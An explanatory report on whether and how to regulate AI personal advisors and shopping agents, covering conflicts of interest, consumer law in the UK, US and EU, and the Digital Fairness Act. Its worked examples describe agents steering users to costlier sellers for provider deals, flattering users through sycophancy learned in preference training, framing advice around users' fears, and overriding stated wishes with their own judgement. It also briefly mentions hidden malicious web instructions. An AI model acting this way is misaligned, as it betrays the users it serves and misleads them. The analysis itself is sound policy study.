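# Whether and how to regulate AI personal advisors to protect user autonomy

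## What AI personal advisors are and what user autonomy means

An **AI personal advisor** is an AI system that recommends choices to a person, or makes and carries out choices for them. These choices range from which television to buy to whether to see a doctor about a symptom. In the United States, 49 per cent of adults now use chatbots, up from 33 per cent two years earlier, according to a Pew Research Center survey covered in TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026).

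The companies behind these systems sometimes earn more from one answer than from another, and they train the systems partly on what users like to hear. People disagree about whether and how the law should respond. Some think existing consumer law and competition are enough. Others want companies to disclose their interests and give users control over the systems, or want legislators to ban manipulation outright. The most demanding proposal is a duty of loyalty, a legal duty to act in another person's interest and not to profit at their expense. All sides appeal to **user autonomy**, a person's ability to form their own aims and decide by their own reasons, without someone else controlling them.

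### From answering to buying

The simplest advisors only answer questions. Gulf News reported in *Users can track spending, subscriptions and investments inside ChatGPT* that ChatGPT's personal finance feature answers questions about budgets, savings goals and unusual spending but cannot execute transactions. Riedl and Desai (2025) argue in *AI Agents and the Law* that this passivity reduces the harm a bad answer can do, because a human must first interpret it and act on it.

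Other advisors rank options. Someone who asks for a laptop recommendation gets three and will seldom find out which others were left out. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, and many of them research products and decide what to buy there. Retailers also run their own assistants. Users of Walmart's assistant, Sparky, spent 35 per cent more per order than the average customer, according to Wahba's *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (2026), though people planning a large purchase may be more likely to use Sparky.

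An **agent** is an advisor that acts as well as recommends, for example by buying or booking. Lawyers use the same word for a person who agrees to act for another and owes them loyalty. Software cannot agree to anything or be fined by a court, so calling it an agent does not determine what legal duties apply. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, launched an agent called Muse in September 2026. It can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for the user, according to *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026). *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set one up within six weeks, that shopping was the most common use, and that the average purchase exceeded $200. OpenAI's equivalents, which it calls dots, became able to pay through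 ChatGPT Wallet in November 2026. For now the user approves each purchase, but OpenAI expects people eventually to delegate purchases within set spending limits, categories or periods, according to *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (Reuters, 2026). Agents would then make contracts that no human has looked at beforehand.

Most people have not gone that far. Manic (2026) reports in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* that more than half of Black Friday shoppers in 2026 used AI to choose, while agents placed about one order in 6,150. Wahba similarly reports that 54 per cent of adults have used AI for some shopping task, but only 23 per cent trust it to handle a transaction. They have some reason for caution. When Visa had 22 agents shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, only 57 per cent of the trips ended in a suitable purchase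 or suggestion. A law written only for agents would therefore miss most of the influence that advisors have today, although Muse's first weeks suggest that this could change quickly.

### The parties and a $450 purchase

Up to three parties besides the user may be involved in a piece of advice. The **provider** is the company that offers the assistant to users, whether or not it trained the underlying model. The model developer is the company that trained the model. The merchant or advertiser wants the sale. One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI both trains and offers ChatGPT, whereas a bank that builds its assistant on a licensed model is only a provider. *Your agent, whose interests?* (Azhar, 2026) points out that Amazon is both a merchant that blocks Muse from its shop and the provider of Buy for Me, an agent that shops on other retailers' sites. The developer can influence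 the advice through training, the provider through the assistant's instructions and the choice of commercial partners, and the merchant or advertiser through money.

In an example from Riedl and Desai, a user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, but buys it at $450 because the agent's provider has a deal with that seller.

The agent stayed within the user's $500 limit, so it disobeyed no instruction, and the user may never learn that the lower offer existed. A human agent who did the same would have breached the duty of loyalty. Riedl and Desai distinguish this case from what they call the errant tool problem, where an agent exceeds the user's wishes by mistake, like the shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43. The $450 purchase differs from such mistakes because it favours a particular party.

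### Why advice departs from the user's interest

The most obvious cause is the provider's commercial incentive. It creates a conflict of interest, meaning that the provider gains from advice that is worse for the user. Osmonbekov reported that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. OpenAI's earlier Instant Checkout charged merchants 4 per cent of the transaction, according to Fortune (2026). If both sellers in the example paid 4 per cent, the provider would earn $18 from the more expensive sale and $17 from the cheaper one, so it would gain $1 by costing the user $25. If only the more expensive seller paid, the provider would gain the full $18. A uniform commission therefore gives the provider a strong reason to prefer a sale to no sale, but only a weak reason to prefer one seller. An exclusive deal makes both reasons strong.

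An incentive to skew advice does not prove that the advice is skewed. Azhar, who buys his flights directly from airlines, questions what the travel site Expedia's payments to Meta mean for him and concludes that "the butler's loyalty can't be in two places." He infers this from who pays Meta and does not show that Muse favours Expedia. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* that Meta has promised to keep Muse conversations away from advertising, but that promise does not remove the transaction fee. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported in *OpenAI联合美国运通、万事达和Visa推出ChatGPT钱包，初期仅限美国成年Pro用户* (2026) that OpenAI will at first take no cut of purchases made through ChatGPT Wallet.

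Training can also produce bad advice, even when no one has a deal to protect. Sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice, can arise from the ordinary way of making a model useful. In the procedure Riedl and Desai describe, the developer first trains a model to predict the next word or word fragment in a large body of text, then fine-tunes it on sample requests with good replies. People then judge the model's replies, and the developer trains a second model, usually called a reward model, to predict those judgements. Finally, the developer adjusts the first model's parameters to make replies with high predicted scores more probable.

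Whatever the judges happen to like passes through this chain, including agreement. In a common version people compare two replies, A and B, and the reward model assigns scores r(A) and r(B) such that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Suppose a reply's score is its apparent quality plus a bonus for agreeing with the user. A candid reply, which tells the user that the product they picked has poor reviews, has quality 7 and no bonus, so it scores 7. A flattering reply has quality 6.5 and a bonus of 1, so it scores 7.5. People then prefer the flattering reply about 62 per cent of the time, and training makes flattery more likely. These numbers are invented, but the flattering reply scores higher whenever the bonus for agreement exceeds the loss in apparent quality.

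A judge comparing two replies can assess only their apparent quality, and cannot see that the product will break six months later. When faults are slow to show, a flattering reply looks almost as good as a better one, so even a slight preference for agreement decides which reply the judge picks. Health is one field where this happens. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful. But people can also find wrong information helpful, and training on their reactions rewards right and wrong information alike. A developer can counter this, for instance by telling its judges to mark flattery down, but it has to do so on purpose, and against its own interest if flattered users come back more often.

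Advice also reflects the provider's own view of what is good for people. Riedl and Desai write that developers have largely settled on training models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and that harmlessness includes taking care with consequential advice. Someone who asks for a crash diet may therefore get a moderate one. Advice involves more of these judgements when an assistant takes the initiative. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas", and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has written of personal agents that will work around the clock on their users' relationships, health and careers. An agent working on both someone's health and career must weigh one against the other, and if the user has not said how, the provider's training will determine the balance. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel,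 Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a long study led from Google DeepMind, argues that assistants should respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society, which means that the user's wishes will not always prevail. The provider may make no money from any of this, and may be right about what would benefit the user.

### Two senses of autonomy

People who say that an advisor threatens autonomy may mean that the user no longer decides for their own reasons, as when a choice comes from a fear somebody has stirred up rather than from anything the user cares about on reflection. They may instead mean that the user lacks real options, or the competence to choose among them. Either problem can occur without the other. A buyer who sees only the $450 offer may reason flawlessly about it and still lack the option that mattered. More options don't guarantee the competence to choose, since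 a buyer facing four hundred listings may be unable to tell them apart.

A **nudge** changes how options are presented in a way that predictably alters behaviour, without forbidding any option or making it much harder or more expensive to choose. For example, a canteen might move fruit to eye level. A **dark pattern** is an interface design that leads users into choices they would otherwise not make, such as a subscription that takes one click to start but a phone call to cancel. In a chat, an advisor can influence choices in similar ways through the order of the options, its wording and what it leaves out. Because some option must come first in any list, an advisor cannot avoid steering, used here in the neutral sense of shifting a user towards one option by any means, good or bad. Manipulation is steering that wrongs the user by bypassing or exploiting their judgement, though scholars dispute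 its exact definition.

### When delegation helps

Delegating a decision is itself a decision, and often a sensible one. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. Azhar reports that one early Muse user asked for compensation for a delayed flight and had $250 of credit five minutes later. For the many people who never file such claims, the agent adds a real option and takes away only the paperwork.

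Whether delegation also respects the user's own reasons depends on what guides the agent. Riedl and Desai imagine someone telling a human agent to send a document overnight for up to $100 and make sure it arrives by ten in the morning. A courier costs $95 and the postal service $75. If the post has been unreliable lately, an agent who picks the courier has acted reasonably and within their authority. Like the agent that made the $450 purchase, this agent chose the more expensive option within the limit. But the courier serves the sender's aim of getting the document there by ten, while the deal behind the $450 purchase serves an aim of the provider's.

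Current controls do not address that difference. When Visa and OpenAI announced their partnership, they planned to let users set spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). ChatGPT Wallet asks the user to check the merchant, item, total and card before paying, 金融界 reported. In the $450 purchase, all four would be correct and the total would be under the cap, so the user would approve it. These checks catch overspending and wrong items, but they would not show the user the $425 offer.

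Delegation can also erode autonomy in the long term. Osmonbekov notes that the more people leave the search to Muse, the more influence Meta has over which sellers they discover. People who have not compared prices for years may also lose the ability to tell when an agent has done it badly. Gabriel and colleagues expect that people may turn to assistants even when choosing life goals. A user who delegates shopping can still judge the result by their own aims, but this is less clearly true of a user who has asked the assistant what to aim for.

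### Four variants of the example

Riedl and Desai's example deals only with the commercial incentive. Four variants cover the rest of the dispute. In each, the item is a desk chair and the $500 limit still applies.

- *The disclosed deal.* Before buying, the agent tells the user that its provider earns money from the $450 seller. The user now knows of the conflict of interest. Unless the agent also mentions the $425 offer, they do not know what it costs them.
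- *The tailored framing.* The agent has a record of earlier conversations in which the user worried about being cheated online. It shows both offers, and dwells on how little anyone knows about the cheaper shop. Every statement it makes may be true.
- *The healthier item.* The two offers are now for different chairs, and the provider has no deal with either seller. The agent buys the $450 chair because it gives better support to the back. The user never mentioned their back, and might or might not thank the agent for thinking of it.
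- *The praised choice.* The user arrives with a favourite of their own, a $480 chair with poor reviews. The agent calls it an excellent pick and orders it. Nobody has overruled the user or made money at their expense, but the user has decided on a false account of how good the chair is.

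## The case for relying on existing law and competition

People can oppose a new regime for AI advisors and still disapprove of the $450 purchase. They argue that the law already forbids most conduct of that kind, and that a provider who gets away with it will lose users to a more honest rival. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, made the legal argument to UK regulators in November 2025, asking them to work from "established principles" and to "avoid artificial distinctions between fast-evolving technologies" (CCIA, 2025). On this view, the rule that forbids a shop assistant to lie about a price also covers the shop's software, and a separate code for software would mostly create legal disputes about where it applies.

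Organisations that responded to a pilot scheme by the UK's digital regulators also preferred enforcement that "avoids agentic-specific primary legislation" and looks at real-world effects, according to IAPP's *UK DRCF highlights risk-based approach to agentic AI*. But they wanted more clarity about how current rules apply to agents.

### One law for people and software

In March 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer and competition law, helped clarify how consumer law applies to AI agents. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) states that businesses are responsible for an AI agent as they would be for an employee, even if another company designed it. A provider therefore cannot pass the blame to the model's developer. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover and may have to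 compensate customers.

In an example close to the $450 purchase, the CMA describes a company whose deal comparison agent asks customers what they want, then recommends the cheapest match. The CMA expects the company to disclose how much of the market the agent searched, how it ranks the results and any links with suppliers. A provider that sent users to a more expensive seller because of a secret deal would struggle to meet that standard. The CMA also states in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) that it is probably unlawful if an agent "steers, pressures or misleads consumers in ways that harm their economic interests".

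The four chair purchases are harder for existing law to address. In the disclosed deal, the provider has revealed its link with the seller, and whether it must also mention the $425 offer is debatable. In the tailored framing, every statement may be true, so a regulator would have to show that dwelling on the user's fear of fraud misled them overall or put undue pressure on them. Calling a badly reviewed chair an excellent pick looks misleading if the agent had the reviews, though the provider might call it an opinion. The user who received the healthier chair had asked for a chair under $500 and got one. Existing law seems to handle hidden commercial deals better than advice that goes wrong for other reasons.

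No one can punish a hidden deal until it is discovered. The user in the $450 purchase never sees the $425 offer, so they don't complain, and without complaints a regulator may not know where to look. Suppose hidden steering earns a company 1 per cent of its turnover each year. A single fine of 10 per cent of turnover outweighs one year's gain only if the company expects a greater than one-in-ten chance of paying it. If the steering goes on for five years before anyone notices, the chance has to be greater than one in two.

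Defenders of existing law can reply that regulators do not depend on complaints. Regulators can make test purchases, as Visa did, and demand internal records once they suspect wrongdoing. Demanding records works only if the records exist, and the CMA lists "strong audit logs" among the safeguards in its case study of a personal shopping agent only as an illustration. A legal duty to record the options an agent considered would be a modest addition to the law and would make the existing prohibitions much easier to enforce.

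### What the UK regulators have and have not said

The CMA supports this position with reservations. It wrote in March that "heavy-handed, sweeping regulation" would be wrong for the UK because it could stunt innovation and growth. In the same report it warned that an agent may not be a "faithful servant". An agent that a company has tuned for sales or engagement could use dark patterns that adapt to each person, making the steering harder to see. The CMA also worried that people who delegate for long enough will lose the ability to spot mistakes, and that pricing agents might learn to keep prices high without any agreement between their owners. It left open whether current consumer protection tools and frameworks are "fit for purpose".

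The CMA works with the regulators of finance (the FCA), data protection (the ICO) and communications (Ofcom) through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). According to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), all four agreed in a March paper that most AI agents fall within existing UK frameworks. Two weeks later, the forum warned that agents blur liability, consent and user control faster than oversight can adapt, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026). The two statements are compatible, because a law can cover conduct that regulators have trouble keeping track of.

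On 30 October 2026, after Muse had appeared in North America, the four DRCF regulators issued a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how existing legal frameworks apply to personal AI agents and how the regulators will coordinate their work. In November they wrote to ministers about what they expect of companies that bring such agents to the UK. Some companies had talked to them early, but "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators", according to a passage quoted in Loosemore's *Latest Agentic Score* (2026). Loosemore welcomes the letter but criticises the government for having no public position on agents that use public services on citizens' behalf. He argues that by waiting, ministers leave large technology companies to set the terms.

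None of this means that new law will never be needed. Regulators would tell companies that existing law applies to agents whether or not they thought it adequate, because they enforce the statutes they have. Relying on existing law also doesn't always mean light regulation. The FCA has said that technology companies could come under financial services regulation once their agents arrange borrowing, facilitate payments or make investment decisions for consumers (Business Quarter, *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI*, 2026).

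The CCIA also asked regulators not to use their discretion "in ways that complicate agentic AI". This request is in some tension with the rest of its case, because if existing law is to be the user's main protection, someone has to enforce it, and enforcement will sometimes complicate a product.

### The Federal Trade Commission

Few US statutes or court decisions mention AI agents, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026), so general law must cover most cases. Some of it fits well enough. The E-SIGN Act, a 2000 federal law on electronic signatures, already recognises "electronic agents", and contracts made through them can be binding. But this helps the seller at least as much as the user, who may be stuck with the $450 purchase.

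Protection for the user comes mainly from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it includes a statement or omission that is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably, on a point that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it meets three conditions:

- it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers;
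- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves;
- benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

The $450 purchase could fail both tests. An agent that presents itself as shopping for the user without disclosing the deal arguably deceives by omission. Under the unfairness test, a $25 loss is small for one person, but the FTC can add up small losses across many people. If 1% of ten million users lost $25 each, the total would be $2.5 million. Users could not have avoided a loss they did not know about. The provider would probably contest the last condition, arguing that such deals pay for a free assistant.

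So far the FTC has mostly used these powers against exaggerated claims about AI products. It took action against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" and agreed to pay $193,000, and against Workado, which claimed 98 per cent accuracy for a tool to detect AI-written text when testing had put the figure at 53 per cent on general content. Those cases concerned what a company told customers about its AI, whereas a case about the $450 purchase would concern what the AI told, or failed to tell, the customer. For that, the FTC would need evidence from inside the system. In September 2025 the agency did order seven companies, including Meta and OpenAI, to supply information about their companion chatbots, but for a study rather than an enforcement case.

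The FTC went further in an earlier case but has since reversed itself. Rytr sold a writing assistant that could produce detailed customer reviews with no basis in the user's experience. The FTC accused the company of giving people the means to deceive and imposed an order in 2024. In December 2025, under new leadership, the agency set the order aside, citing the Trump administration's plan to remove burdens on AI innovation. The statute had not changed, which shows that the protection a broad standard provides also depends on who applies it.

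Penalties are another weak point. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of the general ban, and the Supreme Court held in 2021 that the agency cannot recover customers' money through one of its main routes to court. Amazon agreed in 2025 to pay $2.5 billion over claims that it had enrolled people in its Prime subscription without proper consent and made it hard to leave. But the FTC's case drew on a 2010 statute written specifically for online subscriptions, so it is weak evidence that general law is enough.

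### Federal efforts to override state law

State legislatures can fill gaps that the FTC leaves, but some opponents of new regulation want to stop them. They argue that a company serving the whole country should not have to build fifty versions of an assistant. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override unduly burdensome state AI laws but leave states their general powers to prevent fraud and protect consumers.

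The order also directed the FTC to issue a policy statement in 2026 on how the ban on deception applies to AI, and to explain when that ban displaces state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". The theory is that a state forces a developer to deceive people when it makes the developer alter accurate answers. This hardly applies to personal advisors. A state law that required the agent to mention the $425 offer, for example, would make its answer more accurate. Nor can an executive order or an agency's policy statement repeal a state statute, which only Congress or the courts can displace.

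A person can favor relying on existing law without wanting to override the states. They might think new AI statutes are a mistake and still want state attorneys general to bring ordinary consumer cases. If Congress removed the state laws specific to AI and put nothing in their place, users would have to rely entirely on general consumer law for protection.

### The free-speech objection

Advice is speech, and the First Amendment to the US Constitution limits how governments may regulate it. By this argument, a legislature cannot tell an AI assistant how to give career advice, just as it cannot tell the author of a self-help book how to do so. The Constitution also protects users' right to receive information.

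US courts have recently strengthened part of this argument. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court declined to treat "professional speech" as a separate category with weaker protection. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (March 2026), it considered Colorado's ban on licensed counsellors trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. The Court held that the ban, as applied to a counsellor who used only talk therapy, regulated speech based on viewpoint, and that the lower courts should have examined it more strictly. If even a licensed therapist's words to a patient have that much protection, a state can hardly assume that it may dictate what a general-purpose assistant recommends.

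The law is less settled on whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind a companion chatbot after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

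Even if courts do protect chatbot output, the objection is stronger against some rules than others. Buying a chair and taking a commission are conduct rather than speech. Misleading commercial claims have no constitutional protection, and governments may often require businesses to disclose plain facts about their services. The decision in *Chiles* depended on Colorado having taken a side, because it allowed counsellors to support a young person's identity but not to try to change it. A rule against undisclosed payments would not favour any viewpoint. The objection is much stronger against a law that dictates which truthful things assistants must say about diet, religion or divorce, or that punishes an agent for tailored framing when everything it says is true and the state objects only to the emphasis.

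### Cheaper search and the cost of acting early

Supporters of the existing rules also point to the help people would lose under stricter ones. Comparing energy tariffs, switching broadband providers and cancelling forgotten subscriptions all take time and patience. The CMA notes that these tasks are hardest for households with the least time or confidence, so agents that do them continuously could help vulnerable consumers most.

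On this view, even a biased agent can be an improvement. Someone who never compares prices might have paid $480 for the item. An agent that buys it for $450, when it was available for $425, still saves that person $30. A rule strict enough to drive the agent off the market would leave the person worse off, but if the provider stayed and obeyed the rule, the person would save $55. The argument therefore depends on how providers would respond, and a company's own prediction that it would withdraw is weak evidence. It also assumes that the agent finds a better price than the person would have, which is least likely for people who already shop around.

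Detailed rules for a young technology may also protect people from a business model that is about to disappear. For example, OpenAI dropped its merchant commission, at least at first, when it launched ChatGPT Wallet. A statute written around checkout commissions would not have accounted for this change, but general duties such as "do not mislead" would still apply.

But waiting can also lock in a design. Muse attracted millions of users within weeks, only months after the CMA had described fully autonomous consumer uses as limited. Once people have taught an agent their preferences and merchants have built their systems around its fees, the arrangement becomes hard to change. The argument for waiting therefore applies more to detailed technical rules than to general duties, which leave companies free to change the design. Fiduciary proposals, for example, would impose a broad duty of loyalty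 and need not prescribe how an agent works.

### Competition and Amazon v. Perplexity

The remaining argument is that competition will deter providers from being disloyal to their users. Most people do not yet trust AI to handle a transaction, so rivals can win customers by earning that trust. This works only if new agents can access shops and users can recognise a better agent and switch to it.

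Amazon tried to keep a rival's AI assistant out of its store. Perplexity, an AI search company, offers a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site, according to the court opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). Before Comet's release, Amazon told the company that Perplexity's AI products did not have permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

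Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues. The court reasoned that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission even if users had given theirs, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

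On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how that law applies to AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The judges held that Amazon was unlikely to win because it is the user who accesses the store, with the assistant's help. Judge Milan Smith added that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that on 10 September the court left the August ruling in place.

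This ruling is good evidence that existing law can adapt to agents in a way that favours users. The judges applied a 1986 statute to an AI shopping agent and treated the agent as the user's tool. But the court confined its ruling to the facts before it and left open liability under other laws, according to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction Perplexity*. Rijo (2026) therefore goes too far in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* by claiming that retailers now face agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar". The court also did not order Amazon to admit any agent. A shop can still try to block agents by technical means, and those that identify themselves honestly are the easiest to block.

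Switching between agents would still be a problem even if they all had access to shops. An agent that has learned someone's tastes, budget and history is more useful than a new one, and the CMA warns that people may be unable to transfer this "memory" to another agent. Greenberg Traurig's *AI and Consumer Markets* describes a related concern that companies controlling the underlying models or operating systems could favour their own agents and shut out rivals. The CMA suggests portable data and common technical standards as remedies. Companies might adopt these voluntarily, but the provider with the most users has the least reason to, so competition may itself depend on some regulation.

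The most serious objection to relying on competition is that users cannot see the options an agent passed over. A user will notice if a chair the agent chose is uncomfortable, but not if it cost $25 too much, and may then recommend the agent to friends. If users cannot tell which agents are trustworthy, providers will compete to look trustworthy because that costs less than being trustworthy.

One decent reply is that a suspicious user can give the same request to a second agent, and reviewers can run thousands of test purchases and publish the results. A rival that found the $425 offer would have good reason to advertise it. Such checks should work fairly well for standard goods with public prices. They work less well when the advice depends on a long private history, as with the tailored framing, because a reviewer's test account has no record of the user's fears. They hardly work at all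 for advice about a career or a marriage, because nobody can test how the other choice would have turned out.

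## The case for disclosure and user control

Competition does little for users who cannot tell a loyal agent from a disloyal one, so the obvious remedy is to give them more information. Supporters of disclosure and user control want the law to guarantee that people know who is advising them, who pays for the advice and how much they have delegated. People would decide for themselves what to do with that knowledge, and the state would not judge whether the advice was good.

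### Why leave the verdict to the user

Officials can enforce a duty to disclose payments without deciding what is good for the user. To rule on the purchase of the healthier chair, an official would need to know whether the buyer has a bad back, how much $25 matters to them, and whether they mind an assistant deciding such things unasked. The buyer knows this or can find it out, but the official doesn't. With careers, diets and divorces, people also disagree about what a good outcome would be. A regulator who could punish bad advice would push providers towards advice that officials approve of, and that advice would reach many people because so many use the same few assistants.

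Conflicted advice can also be good value. Suppose a free agent earns commissions and costs its user an average of $4 extra per purchase, while a rival takes no commissions but charges $10 a month. Someone who makes 20 purchases a year would lose $80 with the free agent, less than the $120 annual subscription. Someone who makes 50 purchases would lose $200 and should subscribe. A ban on commissions would take the cheaper option away from the first person. If the commissions were secret, the second person wouldn't know to switch. But users need to know the $4 figure to make this comparison, and a notice that merely reveals a commission doesn't include it.

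Disclosure duties are also easier to enforce than duties to give good advice. To prove that an agent steered someone badly, a regulator has to reconstruct what the agent could have found and why it chose as it did. Proving that a provider hid a payment only requires evidence that the payment was made and not disclosed, and contracts and accounts record payments even when nobody can explain a model's choice. Disclosure duties therefore solve part of the detection problem that weakens existing law, but they don't help detect steering that nobody paid for, such as sycophancy.

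Disclosure notices can help even users who don't read them, because a journalist or a competitor can read them and tell everyone else. But the case for disclosure rests mainly on people being able to use what they learn, and experiments on advisors with conflicts of interest cast doubt on whether they can.

### A law written for people at screens

Christoph Busch, a law professor at the University of Osnabrück, has contributed much of the case for new rules in Europe. In *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (2026), he argues that EU consumer law assumes a human makes the purchase, a premise so obvious that legislators seldom state it. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared, although its publisher, the think tank CERRE, states that the companies are not responsible for the contents.

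The premise fails first for information duties. EU law makes traders provide long lists of details before a sale, and critics have complained for years that these lists overwhelm people. An agent can read every detail and pick out the few that matter to its user. Busch therefore suggests that traders might supply fuller information in machine-readable form, whereas earlier reformers tried to shorten it for humans. This would greatly help the user of an honest agent. It would help the user in the $450 purchase less, because an agent with a conflict of interest may not pass the information on.

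Consent to pay is a harder problem. Under the Consumer Rights Directive, an online buyer must "explicitly acknowledge" the obligation to pay, typically by pressing a button. Busch finds it unclear whether an agent can do this for the buyer or whether the human has to confirm separately. Some agents click through web pages as a person would, so they encounter the button. Others exchange data directly with the shop's software through an API and never see a button or a prominent notice. Nor do they encounter the button that lets consumers withdraw from an online contract, a recent addition to EU law. Busch suggests a "withdrawal API" to do the same job, and more generally wants developers to build information duties and consent into the technical protocols that agents and shops share.

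An agent may also cause losses by buying the wrong product, exceeding a spending limit because of a malfunction, or obeying a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. According to Busch, EU consumer law offers little specific guidance on how to divide liability for these losses among the user, the provider and the trader.

Busch concludes that the law should focus less on the moment of purchase and more on when a person sets up the agent. Fairly light disclosure rules may be enough if the user will review each purchase, but if the agent will buy alone, he thinks stronger design requirements have to make up for the missing human check, perhaps including "circuit-breakers" that require fresh confirmation above a certain price. He also opposes waiting to regulate. The EU regulated online platforms only after a few companies had become entrenched, and he considers acting too late the greater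 risk this time. He would not rely on disclosure alone, since he also wants limits on manipulative design and suggests that providers may need to build loyalty into their agents.

### Articles 26 and 27 of the Digital Fairness Act

In August 2025, Busch warned that an EU law on digital fairness would risk being out of date from the start if it ignored AI agents (Tamim 2025, *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI*). The European Commission published its proposal for the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, with two articles on agents. The Commission's impact assessment cites Busch's work, and he calls these articles the most innovative part of the proposal (Dolejš, *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*).

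The rules apply to any "automated system", which Article 3 defines as software that can make decisions and take actions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding a contract, without human intervention. Software that can buy on its own is covered even if its user approves every purchase. The software also doesn't have to meet the AI Act's definition of AI. The law firm Bristows, cited by Dolejš, thinks the definition of an automated system may include simple shopping tools with fixed rules. A printer that reorders its own ink, an example from Freshfields' *Digital Fitness Check and Digital Fairness Act Part 6 Automated Contracting*, would probably be covered.

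A chatbot that can only recommend a chair would not be covered, because a recommendation has no legal effect. This leaves a large gap, since far more people use AI to choose products than to buy them. The Act's general rules on misleading practices, carried over from older law, would still apply to hidden advertising in a recommendation.

Article 26 places its duties on the trader that makes the system available to consumers. This can be a shop with its own assistant or the provider of an agent that buys from many shops, according to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026). When someone first uses the agent, they must actively choose one of three settings:

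- the user confirms every contract that the agent proposes;
- the user confirms only some contracts, according to criteria they set, such as a maximum price;
- the user confirms nothing, and the agent concludes contracts alone.

Dolejš reports that the provider then has to send the user a record of the choice in a form they can keep, and that the user may change the setting at any time. The provider must also supply tools for adjusting the agent that are easy to find and understand. According to the overview in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), Article 29 prohibits any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with these rules. A provider therefore could not hide the stricter settings behind several menus.

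Before asking for consent, the agent must present the contract's key facts, including the price and the trader's identity. The recitals, the explanatory passages at the start of an EU law, state that using an agent does not waive consumer rights, even for users who have chosen not to confirm anything. Such a user could therefore normally return a chair the agent bought, as with other online purchases.

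Article 27 eases the information duties when software acts on both sides of the sale. This follows Busch's reasoning about agents and screens, since notices written for people are of little use when no one reads them. Article 26 does not cover financial services, so people who delegate decisions such as choosing a loan will have to rely on other law, even though a poor choice of loan can cost them far more than a poor choice of chair.

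These provisions address Busch's question about consent better than his question about liability. They establish that a person may authorise an agent to make purchases on its own, but a choice of settings does not determine who bears the loss when the agent misreads the request and orders six chairs.

### Stopping "double agents"

Under Article 26(4)(b), if the provider receives any payment for proposing a contract, or has any other conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent must disclose this and obtain the user's confirmation, even if the user has told it never to ask. Dolejš reports that Busch has described the rule's purpose as preventing AI agents from becoming "double agents".

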